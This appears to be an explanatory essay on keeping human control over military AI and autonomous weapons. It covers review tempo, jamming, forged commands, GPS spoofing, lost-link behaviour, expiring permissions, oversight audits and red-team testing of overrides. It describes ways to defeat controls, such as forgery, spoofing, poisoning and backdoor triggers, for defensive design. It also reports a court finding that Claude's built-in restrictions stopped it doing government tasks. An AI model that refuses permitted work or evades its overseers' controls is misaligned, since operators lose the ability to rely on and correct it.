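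Keeping people out of the loop can make a system safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The Navy's manual tells the pilot to "attempt to remain out of the loop" during the launch, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle better than a pilot can. But a catapult launch is nearly the same every time, and no enemy is feeding the computer false data. Kahn's own remedy for poor human judgment is better training, testing and doctrine.

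The argument from Lavender is weaker than it looks. Another officer told reporters that 36,000 more targets were waiting. At 14.4 minutes each, ten reviewers working around the clock would need 36 days to get through them, which is a long time in a battle but not in a war that lasts months. Commanders chose how fast to work through the list, as they could not have done with an incoming missile. Hill and Gerras describe what happens when people are given too many cases, which is as much a reason to give reviewers fewer cases as to remove the reviewers.

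The case for letting the machine act without human review is stronger in a war against an enemy whose weapons also act at machine speed, because waiting may get the force's own people killed. But even for such a war, proponents of this view give no measurements showing that the machine alone makes fewer mistakes than the machine with a hurried reviewer. The F/A-18 shootdown shows what can happen when a false track leads to a launch without anyone deciding to fire.

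They have good reason to object to a pretense of human review. If a force can spare only 20 seconds for a decision that needs ten minutes, it should admit that the system is working without human review and restrict the system accordingly. Otherwise, commanders may accept riskier recommendations because they believe somebody is checking them.

### Slower tempo, fewer cases and earlier limits

Slowing down is the easiest remedy when the target will still be there tomorrow. A barracks or a school, like the one in Minab, stays where it is, while a mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes. A headquarters can therefore sort recommendations by how long the target is likely to remain and fully review those for fixed targets. Requiring the reviewer to look something up, such as when somebody last saw soldiers at the site, would be better than simply locking the "approve" button for ten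 minutes. A lock would achieve little because the reviewer can spend the time on something else.

To limit the number of cases, the force should first decide how long a proper review takes. If it takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers on duty can handle 480 recommendations a day, and the software should pass on no more than that. The other 520 in the earlier example would have to wait. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 21 reviewers on duty at any time, or 63 people in three shifts. That would reduce the staff savings that make such software attractive, but perhaps not by much. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

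Psychologists have found that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action, so an operator who is unsure may feel safer doing nothing. If the weapon fires unless someone stops it, doing nothing lets it fire. Wherever time allows, a recommendation should therefore lapse if the operator doesn't respond. Refusing should also take no more effort than approving, and operators should not be penalized for honest refusals.

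When a crew has only seconds, the remaining option is to set limits in advance. Before a battle, officers have hours to argue about which kinds of track the automatic mode may engage, in which direction and at what speed. The Patriot allowed few such limits because its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. A more adjustable mode might fire on its own only at objects on a steep ballistic path and leave everything that flies like an aircraft to the crew. That would have protected the Tornado if the radar had measured its path correctly, but not the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile.

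The safe corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended have a different weakness. They protect friendly aircraft without requiring anyone to decide in seconds, but pilots have to stay inside them, and an enemy who learns where the corridors are can send a missile through one.

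## Keeping control when the link is jammed or forged

Safe corridors protect an aircraft even if no order gets through, but most overrides depend on a message reaching the weapon. A drone usually gets its orders by radio or satellite, and an enemy can transmit signals to try to jam or forge them. Communications links are a "primary target of the adversary" in drone operations, according to what appears to be an April 2011 report by the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, quoted by the News Tribune.

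*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores cyberweapons for human control, and gives an override only half marks if aborting requires a channel that may be unavailable. Most remotely operated drones would also get no more than half marks on this scale.

### Blocked, delayed and forged commands

An enemy can block a command by jamming, which means transmitting a signal that drowns out the real one. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian electronic-warfare officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the operator's signal to a song. A jammer can play something louder, or play another rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't make out the words. If jamming blocks only the signal to the drone, the operator may still receive live video of an attack but be unable to stop it.

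A *delayed* command arrives too late. Distance alone causes little delay. An order relayed by a satellite 36,000 kilometers up takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, and a drone flying at 30 meters per second covers about 7 meters in that time. Interference causes longer delays because the equipment has to resend garbled messages. If a clean copy takes 8 seconds to get through, the drone flies 240 meters before receiving it.

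A late order can also be applied to the wrong target. If an operator refuses "the current target" but the drone has moved on to the next one by the time the order arrives, the drone will already have attacked the target the operator meant to refuse, and will now skip a valid one. Each order should therefore name its target, and the drone should confirm receipt. If no confirmation comes, the operator should assume that the order failed, although it may have arrived and only the confirmation been lost.

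A *forged* command comes from the enemy, but it arrives on time and the drone obeys it. Secret's unit has sent Russian drones false commands "while pretending to be the original operator", and for a time this made some of them fall to the ground. A stronger transmitter can help against jamming, but it doesn't stop a drone from obeying forged commands.

### How a drone recognizes its own operator

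*Authentication* protects against forgery by checking who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Before launch, the crew loads the same secret number, called a key, into the drone and the control station. The station uses a formula to compute a short code from the key and each command, then sends the code with the command. The drone repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. With a 64-bit code, a forger without the key has one chance in 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, of guessing correctly.

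An enemy could still record a genuine "stop" and transmit it again the next day. To prevent this, the station numbers its commands and the drone rejects any number it has already received. Each drone should also have its own key, so an enemy who captures one drone can't command the rest.

If a remote stop command is not authenticated, an enemy can forge it and stop the weapon. The danger grows with the number of weapons that obey the same command, since a single forged broadcast could put a whole swarm on hold.

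If a drone authenticates every command, it will reject a genuine stop when it has the wrong key. Designers should test the keys before launch and have the drone treat a run of rejected commands as a loss of contact, rather than exempt the stop command from authentication. An enemy could trigger this response by sending invalid commands, but an enemy able to do that could probably have jammed the link anyway.

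### What the weapon does after losing contact

Authentication can't get a command through jamming, so designers have to decide beforehand what the weapon will do when no command arrives. An enemy can trigger that behavior on purpose by jamming the link, so designers should consider what the enemy would gain from each option.

The weapon can *continue* its mission, which gives an enemy the least reason to jam it. ARI considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because otherwise the weapon may go inert. ARI also points out that the human fail-safe is absent then. An enemy can put out a decoy that the operator would have recognized and jam the link so that the operator can't intervene.

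A weapon that *holds fire* keeps flying and tracking but attacks nothing. US policy requires something close to this from semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which may not choose new targets after losing contact. The enemy is safe from the weapon for as long as the jamming lasts, perhaps long enough to move a convoy. But a jammer has to keep transmitting, which makes it easier to find.

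If the weapon *returns*, its owner gets it back, but the enemy has repelled an attack without firing a shot. According to Secret, some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal and set off again once the jamming stops. The Ukrainian unit has used this behavior to keep drones circling until they run out of fuel. A drone that needed a new order before resuming would avoid this trap, but would abandon its mission after a brief interruption.

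*Landing* ends the flight soonest and may be the safest choice over friendly territory, if nobody is underneath. Over enemy territory, it gives the enemy an intact drone, with its software and possibly a live warhead.

To prevent that, a weapon can *self-neutralize* by permanently disarming its warhead, erasing its keys or destroying itself. But the enemy can then destroy the weapon with only a radio signal. According to a news report reposted by UAS Vision, US officials have said that the RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone Iran captured in 2011 had no self-destruct mechanism.

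A weapon can also use several of these behaviors in turn. It might hold fire immediately, wait 30 seconds for the link to come back, fly to an empty area and then disarm itself permanently. Putting the reversible steps first limits what an enemy can gain from brief jamming.

### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

The instructions for when contact is lost are software too, and they can fail when nobody can correct them. On August 2, 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, from Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, FlightGlobal reported. A program was supposed to bring the aircraft straight back to land. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quoted a Navy commander as saying, "That did not happen as planned."

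The Fire Scout instead flew 23 miles north-northwest into restricted airspace, according to a Navy captain quoted by The Register (2010). It was about 40 miles from Washington, a spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators switched to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the aircraft at a nearby field.

None of these accounts mentions an enemy or jamming. The Navy blamed a software fault and restricted Fire Scout flights, and The Register adds that a user's action reportedly contributed. Using a second ground station worked in Maryland, but it might not have worked in a war, since a jammer near the aircraft could have blocked both stations. A weapon therefore needs a separate way to check that it is actually returning. For example, if it is still getting farther from home a minute after starting its return, it could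 switch to landing in an empty area.

### Finding the way home on a false position

Even faultless return software depends on an accurate position for the drone. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas and a team of students took control of a small hovering drone at White Sands, New Mexico, from about a kilometer away by sending false civilian GPS signals. The signals gave the drone's receiver a wrong position without any sign of a fault. University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover is technically feasible.

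The Department of Homeland Security had invited the team, and the target was a civilian drone, according to GPS World. The test showed that an attacker can steer a drone with false navigation signals, without touching its command link, so authenticating the operator's commands is not enough. It didn't show that the same method works on a fast-moving military drone, whose receiver may use encrypted signals.

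Iran claims to have done this to the RQ-170 six months earlier. Both sides agree that the United States lost the drone in late 2011 and that Iran obtained it. Iran displayed it on television, largely intact. The drone never returned to its base, although the defense analyst Loren Thompson told reporters that it was programmed to do so if its data link failed (Dawn, 2011).

The Iranian explanation comes from an unnamed engineer quoted in Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said Iranian specialists jammed the link to force the drone onto autopilot, then sent false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran while calculating that it was at its base in Afghanistan. But Iran's military had first announced that it shot the drone down. A senior US official told Fox News that the spoofing claim was "ludicrous". Ragan reported in SecurityWeek that the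 head of the US Air Force had told Reuters that Iran had nothing to do with the loss. The Air Force did not publish the cause.

Public evidence doesn't establish whether Iran spoofed the drone. WIRED's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) described spoofing as possible but much harder than Iran made it sound. Some US officials took the drone's failure to return as a sign of malfunction. That argument is weak, because a drone following its return program from a false position would also have missed its base. The Texas test makes part of Iran's story more plausible, but it isn't evidence that Iran spoofed the drone.

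A designer can prepare for both explanations by giving the drone a second way to find its position, such as motion sensors or a camera that compares the ground with stored pictures. Motion sensors accumulate errors over time and cameras work poorly in cloud, but false satellite signals don't directly affect either. If the two positions disagree, the drone should not attack anything based on the satellite position.

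### Permission that expires

Jamming can block a stop command, but designers can build a weapon that stops without one. For example, the operator gives a drone permission to attack for a limited time and keeps renewing it. When the permission runs out, the drone holds fire. To stop the drone, the operator can let the permission expire. An enemy who wants a faulty drone to keep attacking would have to forge a renewal.

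The length of the permission determines how far the drone can go unsupervised. At 30 meters per second with a 120-second permission, it can fly

30 × 120 = 3,600 meters, or 3.6 kilometers.

A weapon that can turn in any direction could attack anywhere within a circle of about 41 square kilometers. If its permission to attack lasts only 20 seconds, the circle's radius shrinks to 600 meters and its area to about 1.1 square kilometers.

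Shorter permissions also make jamming more effective. Suppose the station sends a renewal every 10 seconds and interference blocks half of them at random. A 20-second permission lapses if two renewals in a row fail, which has a 25% chance (0.5²). A 120-second permission lapses only if twelve in a row fail, which has about a 0.02% chance (0.5¹²). Real jamming often blocks many messages in a row, so the longer permission would lapse more often than that. But the enemy would still have to keep jamming for six times as long.

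Planners can use the map to choose how long the permission should last. If the nearest village is 1.5 kilometers from where the drone will be operating, and the drone flies at 30 meters per second, the permission should last no more than 1,500 / 30 = 50 seconds. If ordinary interruptions to the link last longer than that, the force needs a slower drone, a better link or a different place to operate.

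Spoofing can give a GPS receiver the wrong time as well as the wrong location, so a drone that gets the time from satellites might treat an expired permission as valid. It should instead count the seconds since the last renewal on its own clock. Automatic renewal is also a problem, because it shows that the control station has power but not that anyone is watching. Making the operator press a button every 20 seconds doesn't solve this, since they will soon do it by reflex. One compromise is for the station to renew automatically only while the operator has the drone's video open and has recently confirmed the target.

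### Limits set before launch

Some weapons have to work for hours without contact, so a permission that lasts seconds is no use. Their operators can instead limit the area, duration and target type before launch. For example, a commander might allow a weapon to attack only warships, within a certain stretch of open sea, for the next two hours. Bad data can defeat the area and target-type limits, whether they are set before launch or during a mission, but it can't defeat a time limit that runs on the weapon's own clock. If the weapon may attack only when all three limits are met, the other two still apply after an enemy defeats one.

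In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes putting such decisions into an *advance control directive*, a document that governs an autonomous system while people can't reach it. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to refuse certain treatments in case they later become unable to decide. Devitt's version would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, and the missions and risks the commander authorizes. It would also record who is responsible for which functions and what the system must log for later review.

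Before signing, the commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. The simulation could slow down a cyber defense that acts too fast for people to follow, or speed up an undersea patrol where little happens for long periods. This would give people time to deliberate that they would not have during the mission.

The medical comparison also provides a good argument against the proposal. Devitt acknowledges much evidence that advance care directives are not linked to the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations beforehand rarely cover what happens. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to a few functions and can't change its mind. But a machine that can't depart from its instructions may carry them out after they have stopped making sense, whereas a doctor can at least ask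 the family when a directive doesn't fit the case.

Directives therefore suit places where little is likely to change. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots searching tunnels for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable a ship. In a town, where a school bus can turn into the street a minute after launch, even a careful directive should expire quickly. A directive for any weapon should also state what the weapon does after losing contact and how long each permission lasts. Devitt does not list these two items separately among a directive's contents.

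### What jamming has done in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has moved the human decision earlier in many attacks. Much of the country's drone fleet now has a target lock. An operator finds and marks a target, and software then steers the drone into it even if the link fails. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) attributes this description to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) likewise reports that people still fly the drones by hand until neural networks take over for the last stretch.

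A person still chooses the target, but if the link fails after the drone locks on, that person can't call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Jamming is one reason for the move to autonomy. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Business Insider that autonomy also lets one operator control more drones.

Jamming over Kyiv may have left no person choosing the drones' targets. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, said on December 2, 2026, that one Ukrainian system stops Russia's Shahed attack drones from using GPS to reach targets and another disrupts those flown by radio. As a result, he said, the drones were attacking essentially "anywhere" with their onboard guidance. Attacks that day killed nine people and damaged four apartment buildings, the opera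 house and the German embassy.

Beskrestnov inferred this from the pattern of the strikes, and Russia has not confirmed it. If he is right, the jamming protected the intended targets but moved the danger to whoever was below. Jamming may still have been the right choice, because accurate strikes might have killed more people. But it shows that jamming a link does little to stop a weapon designed to continue without it. According to Beskrestnov, Shaheds that lose remote guidance normally search for a target until they run out of fuel, but Russia used a different algorithm that day.

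Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage of a drone. This helps establish what the drone could do, but software alone can't prove that no operator picked the target.

Interference may also be sending drones into countries that are not at war. Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace 39 times in 2026, and six came down there (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). One hit a power plant's chimney. Estonia's defense minister listed mistakes in setting routes and Russian electronic interference among the possible causes. At least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during one night in November, and NATO sent up jets (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*,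 2026).

Russia has also made its drones less dependent on satellites by having them compare the terrain with stored images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). This helps a drone find its way but does not reconnect it with its operator.

Both sides have also found ways to keep the operator connected. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russian long-range drones now carry live cameras and form mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another. Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which have no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these make up 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but while it holds, the operator can see the target and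 call off the attack until the last moment.

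## Deciding who may intervene and keeping the control usable

A drone operator whose fiber-optic cable is unbroken can call off an attack, but may not know whether they are allowed to. In The Gilmer Mirror, the behavioral scientist Gleb Tsipursky lists five questions that any organization using military AI should be able to answer: who can stop the system, what that person can see, how fast a pause takes effect, who investigates a mistaken recommendation, and what has to change before the system is used again. "The commander" would be a correct answer to the first question in almost any army, but it is little help if the commander is asleep when the system needs to be stopped.

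### One page of authority

Suppose a brigade's targeting cell works around the clock in three shifts. On each shift, a captain leads ten reviewers who check the output of a target-recommendation system. A duty officer, a major, passes approved targets to the firing units. The unit and its time limits are imaginary. Its answers to the five questions fit on one page.

| Question | The unit's answer |
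|---|---|
| Who can stop one target? | Any reviewer, without asking |
| Who can hold all recommendations? | Any reviewer or technician, without asking; they tell the captain at once |
| Who can shut the software down? | The captain, or the senior reviewer if the captain doesn't answer within two minutes |
| Who can cancel strikes already ordered? | The duty officer, or the deputy if the duty officer doesn't answer within one minute |
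| Who covers the night? | A duty officer and a deputy, both awake and in the building; nobody has to wake the commander to stop anything |
| What can they see? | The original picture, the date somebody last observed the target, and every order based on the recommendation |
| How fast does it work? | A hold blocks new recommendations within 5 seconds; firing units confirm a cancellation within 60 |
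| Who can restart? | The duty officer after a hold; the commander or deputy commander after a shutdown |
| What if a reviewer and a superior disagree? | The target stays on hold while somebody finds a second source; the duty officer may then overrule the reviewer, in writing and by name. If the target is about to fire, the duty officer may overrule at once and explain within the hour |
| Who investigates errors? | An officer from outside the cell, who reports within 72 hours |
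| What changes before reuse? | A technician fixes the cause and reruns the tests, and the commander signs |

This order makes stopping easier than restarting. If only one officer could stop the system, and that officer worked 12 hours a day, five days a week, nobody on duty could stop it for 108 of the week's 168 hours, or 64% of the time.

Letting every reviewer order a hold also makes it more likely that somebody will act on a fault. If each of the ten has a 20% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, at least one will notice 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of the time. The real figure would be lower because they all read the same display. False stops also become more likely. If each reviewer has a 1% chance per shift of ordering a hold by mistake, about 10% of shifts will have one (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or roughly two a week. A headquarters that strikes fixed targets can tolerate that rate, but a ship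 under missile attack can't, so its captain would do better to let only one or two people on watch hold all fire and to give everyone else a quick way to reach them.

The time limits for deputies are meant to prevent arguments. If an order gives the deputy authority "in the absence of" the duty officer, people can disagree about whether an officer who isn't answering the radio is absent. If the duty officer returns and contradicts the deputy, the stop should stand until the two have spoken. Restarting by accident can be deadly, as in 2003, when an order meant only to ready Patriot launchers led to a launch.

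Disagreements between ranks are harder to settle with a written rule. Suppose a lieutenant reviewing targets at night rejects a barracks because its record is nine years old, while the major wants to strike before dawn. This order delays the strike until somebody finds a recent picture. The major may still decide to strike, perhaps for a good reason such as an intercepted message that the lieutenant isn't cleared to read, but must first look at the new evidence and sign the decision. Tsipursky asks whether a junior analyst feels permitted to challenge a superior's interpretation. A written rule helps because the lieutenant can point to it without accusing the major of carelessness.

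The exception for targets about to fire is the weak point, because a duty officer in a hurry can call almost any target urgent. The outside investigator should therefore count how often each duty officer uses it.

### What the US auditors found

Outsiders can rarely tell whether real units have orders like this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides some evidence about the organizations above those units in *Artificial Intelligence* (report GAO-27-107837, October 2026). The report examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's program for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. A central office writes the program's guidance, and the armed services and defense agencies carry it out.

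GAO surveyed ten of these services, agencies and commands in the summer of 2025 about one AI project each, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarizes the answers. All ten had taken at least one step to apply the program's principle on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But four had not identified operational risks, and four said no requirements for their project matched the program's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. That last answer is the most worrying for an override, because people are unlikely to stop a system over its errors if nobody is checking its output.

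The council where the services are supposed to work out shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The Bot Mutiny article *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that four of the organizations told GAO they had problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own oversight. The council now meets again, but it has no charter defining its members' roles or how often they meet, and GAO warns that it could stop meeting again.

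The program's office is also understaffed, with just three of its ten authorized positions filled as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still unfinished. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. An older GAO recommendation, that the Pentagon fully define and identify its AI workforce, remains open.

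The survey covered ten projects out of at least 378, and GAO cautions that its results can't be generalized to the rest. The organizations described their own work, mostly before the Pentagon's push for speed in January 2026 and before the war with Iran. As Tsipursky notes, the findings don't establish that any AI system harmed anyone. A survey also can't show whether an operator could have stopped one. A brigade might have an excellent order even if seven Pentagon positions are vacant. The findings matter more for what happens after an error, because a lesson learned in the Navy is less likely to reach the Army if the council responsible for sharing it isn't meeting.

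### When the supplier can change the model

The Air Force also told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data and algorithms. A supplier may have powers over a system that aren't listed in the unit's order. It can restrict a model through contract terms or by training it to refuse certain tasks. It can also change it by issuing a new version, or withdraw it by ending access. Any of these could amount to a false stop for a unit during an operation.

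The Pentagon and Anthropic have fought since early 2026 over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth designated Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* reports that the designation ended a $200 million contract.

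In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objects to the limits on practical grounds. When he raised scenarios with Anthropic, the company offered one exception for a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond and another for a drone swarm, but Michael said he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, Michael also wrote that the episode raised concerns that the company might make its software stop working.

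Anthropic replied that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. It said the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. It suggested the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. It also told the court that it has no back door or remote kill switch.

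On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. On the kill switch, the majority said that Anthropic shapes the model's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. It also held that the law on supply chain risks doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

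A judge in California had reached a different result in August on a separate designation under a narrower law. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may stop using Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that that court's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

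Whichever side wins, a commander who relies on a commercial model can't be sure that an update won change how it behaves. The Pentagon is right that a company doesn't need a remote switch to disrupt an operation, because a new version might refuse a task that the old one performed. But the same is true of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms. A contract that allows all lawful uses settles what the military may ask a model to do, but next month's version could still do it less well or make mistakes that reviewers haven't learned to look for.

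The Washington Examiner op-ed *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* proposes that the government keep the contractual and technical authority to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and continue operating if the relationship with the supplier breaks down. These demands are sensible, but freezing a version blocks security fixes as well as unwanted changes, and operating without the supplier requires a copy of the model, the computers to run it, and people who know how to do so.

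The alternative is to have a second supplier ready. Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. Switching was slow. On September 10, eight days after the 180 days ran out, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Maven targeting system had moved months earlier. A unit that might have to change models during a war should practice with both beforehand, because its reviewers will find different errors in each.

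The unit's order should still include the supplier, because it may be the first to learn that somebody has poisoned its model. The supplier should have the duty officer's number and be able to recommend a hold. Before deployment, it should also disclose every kind of task the model will refuse, so that planners can work around those limits or reject them. Otherwise, a crew may discover a limit during an attack, when a refusal is to them a malfunction.

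### Keeping the order up to date

After each software update, a technician should rerun a fixed set of past cases, including known errors, and check that a hold still reaches the firing units. The set has to be large because a version that fails on 1% of cases has a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about a 5% chance of passing 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). Even 300 cases won't expose a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger.

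The override log should record each refusal and hold, the reason for it, the software version and, some weeks later, whether the person was right. The last entry is the hardest to fill in because the unit may never learn the true use of a refused target that nobody strikes, although a later photograph will settle some cases. The unit also has to check a sample of approvals, since errors that reviewers missed don't appear in a log of refusals.

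People can easily fail to learn from near misses, in which somebody catches an error before it does harm. The captain of the Lion Air flight before the fatal one used the cut-out switches but did not report it, and the next crew took off with the same fault. A targeting cell should assign an investigator and a deadline to every justified hold, as it would if the system had hit a school.

Manual skills need practice. The Air France 447 pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude without having trained for it. To practice, a cell could work without its software for one shift a month, but it won't be able to do everything by hand. The US Army corps that used Maven needed 20 people to match a cell of more than 2,000, so without the software those 20 might manage a hundredth of the work. The unit should decide in advance which targets it would still develop.

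All of this depends on people who are willing to object. Tsipursky asks whether an operator can report an error without being punished for slowing the mission. That protection has to cover objections that turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example of alerts from a second source, it was right to hold the flagged targets even though about three in four were valid, so an analyst who objected to each of them would usually have been wrong about the target. A superior who rates analysts by how often their objections prove correct will teach them not to object. It is fairer to judge an objection by the evidence the analyst had at the time, and to have somebody outside the chain of command handle complaints of reprisal.

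### Reading a falling override rate

Suppose reviewers refused 80 of 2,000 recommendations in January but only 20 of 2,000 in June. The commander might conclude from the log that the software has improved.

A drop in refusals may mean that the software has improved, or that the reviewers have become less careful. Suppose 100 of January's recommendations were wrong and the reviewers caught 80% of them. (This ignores valid targets refused by mistake.) If an update has since cut the number of wrong recommendations to 25, and the reviewers still catch 80%, they will refuse 20 and miss 5. But if the software hasn't improved and the reviewers have got used to clicking "approve", they may catch only 20% of 100 errors, in which case they will also refuse 20 but miss 80.

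The number of refusals in the log depends on how many errors the system makes and what share of them reviewers catch, so a few errors mostly caught can produce the same count as many errors mostly missed. To tell these cases apart, the unit has to measure the share directly. Somebody outside the cell can plant recommendations known to be wrong, such as a strike on a clinic that an old record lists as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers refuse. Airport security tests its screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags.

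If the reviewers refuse 40 of 50 planted errors in June, they are catching about 80%, and their 20 real refusals suggest there were 25 real errors (20 / 0.8). If they refuse only 10 of the 50, the estimate rises to 100 (20 / 0.2). Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 20%, but not from one of 70%, because the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

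A reviewer could approve a planted target, and a gun could then fire at it. Software can block planted entries from reaching a firing unit, but it might fail. It would be safer to plant errors only among targets that nobody plans to strike for several days, and to have a person remove them before the list goes out. A gun crew with seconds to decide should face planted errors only in a simulator, even though people who know they are in a simulator may pay closer attention than they would on duty.

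Planted errors also have to be as varied and as hard to spot as real ones. If they always come from old database records, reviewers will learn to check the dates, and their scores will rise even though they still approve strikes on decoys.

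## Testing the override against an adversary

An enemy who learns that reviewers check the dates on records will supply false records with recent dates. A test of the override therefore has to include someone trying to beat it, and should preferably take place before the unit depends on the system in combat.

### From a list of failures to a red team

Testers should begin by writing down the failures that the override has to catch. Each entry should be specific enough to test, such as "the software labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, and the reviewer has ten minutes," rather than "the system makes a mistake." *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation of a Pentagon research program, marks eight points at which an enemy could attack a battlefield AI system. An enemy might stage scenes that end up in the training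 data, corrupt the feed from a sensor, break into the database, or paint a vehicle with a pattern that triggers a backdoor. For each failure, testers should record before the test which override ought to stop it and what result would count as a pass. If they choose the pass mark afterwards, they will be tempted to set it at whatever the crew achieved.

Next, testers check the mechanism without relying on anyone's judgment. A script repeatedly sends a hold order while the network is busy, the battery is low or the link is losing messages. It records whether every weapon and firing unit stopped and how long each took.

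Once the mechanism works, testers evaluate the crew. The crew handles a normal mix of recommendations at the pace and hours expected in war. Few of the recommendations are wrong, because people would check much more carefully than they do on an ordinary night if half the cases were wrong. Some sessions should contain no errors, so that testers can count how often the crew stops a system that is working correctly.

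Testers then test the hold and the crew together, because some failures appear only in combination. The hold may work in a bench test and the crew may spot wrong targets in a classroom, but if a lost link freezes the screen on the last image, the crew may mistake it for live video.

Finally, a *red team*, people assigned to attack the system as an enemy would, tries to defeat the whole arrangement. It gets the design documents and changes its methods after seeing the results of each round. For example, if the crew has started to consult a second camera, the red team attacks that camera. The designers fix the weaknesses it finds, and it attacks again, because a fix can create a new weakness.

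### Five measures

Suppose a targeting cell handles 1,000 recommendations in an exercise, and testers have planted 60 errors among them. The results here are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed | Share of planted errors that somebody questioned | 54 of 60, or 90% |
| Time from error to suspension | From the moment false data enters the system until the last unit stops acting on it | Half within 70 seconds; slowest 6 minutes |
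| False stops | Share of valid recommendations that the crew stopped | 47 of 940, or 5% |
| Wrongly approved actions | Planted errors that led to a simulated order to fire | 8 of 60, or 13% |
| Recovery time | From suspension until the system again works properly on valid targets | 14 minutes |

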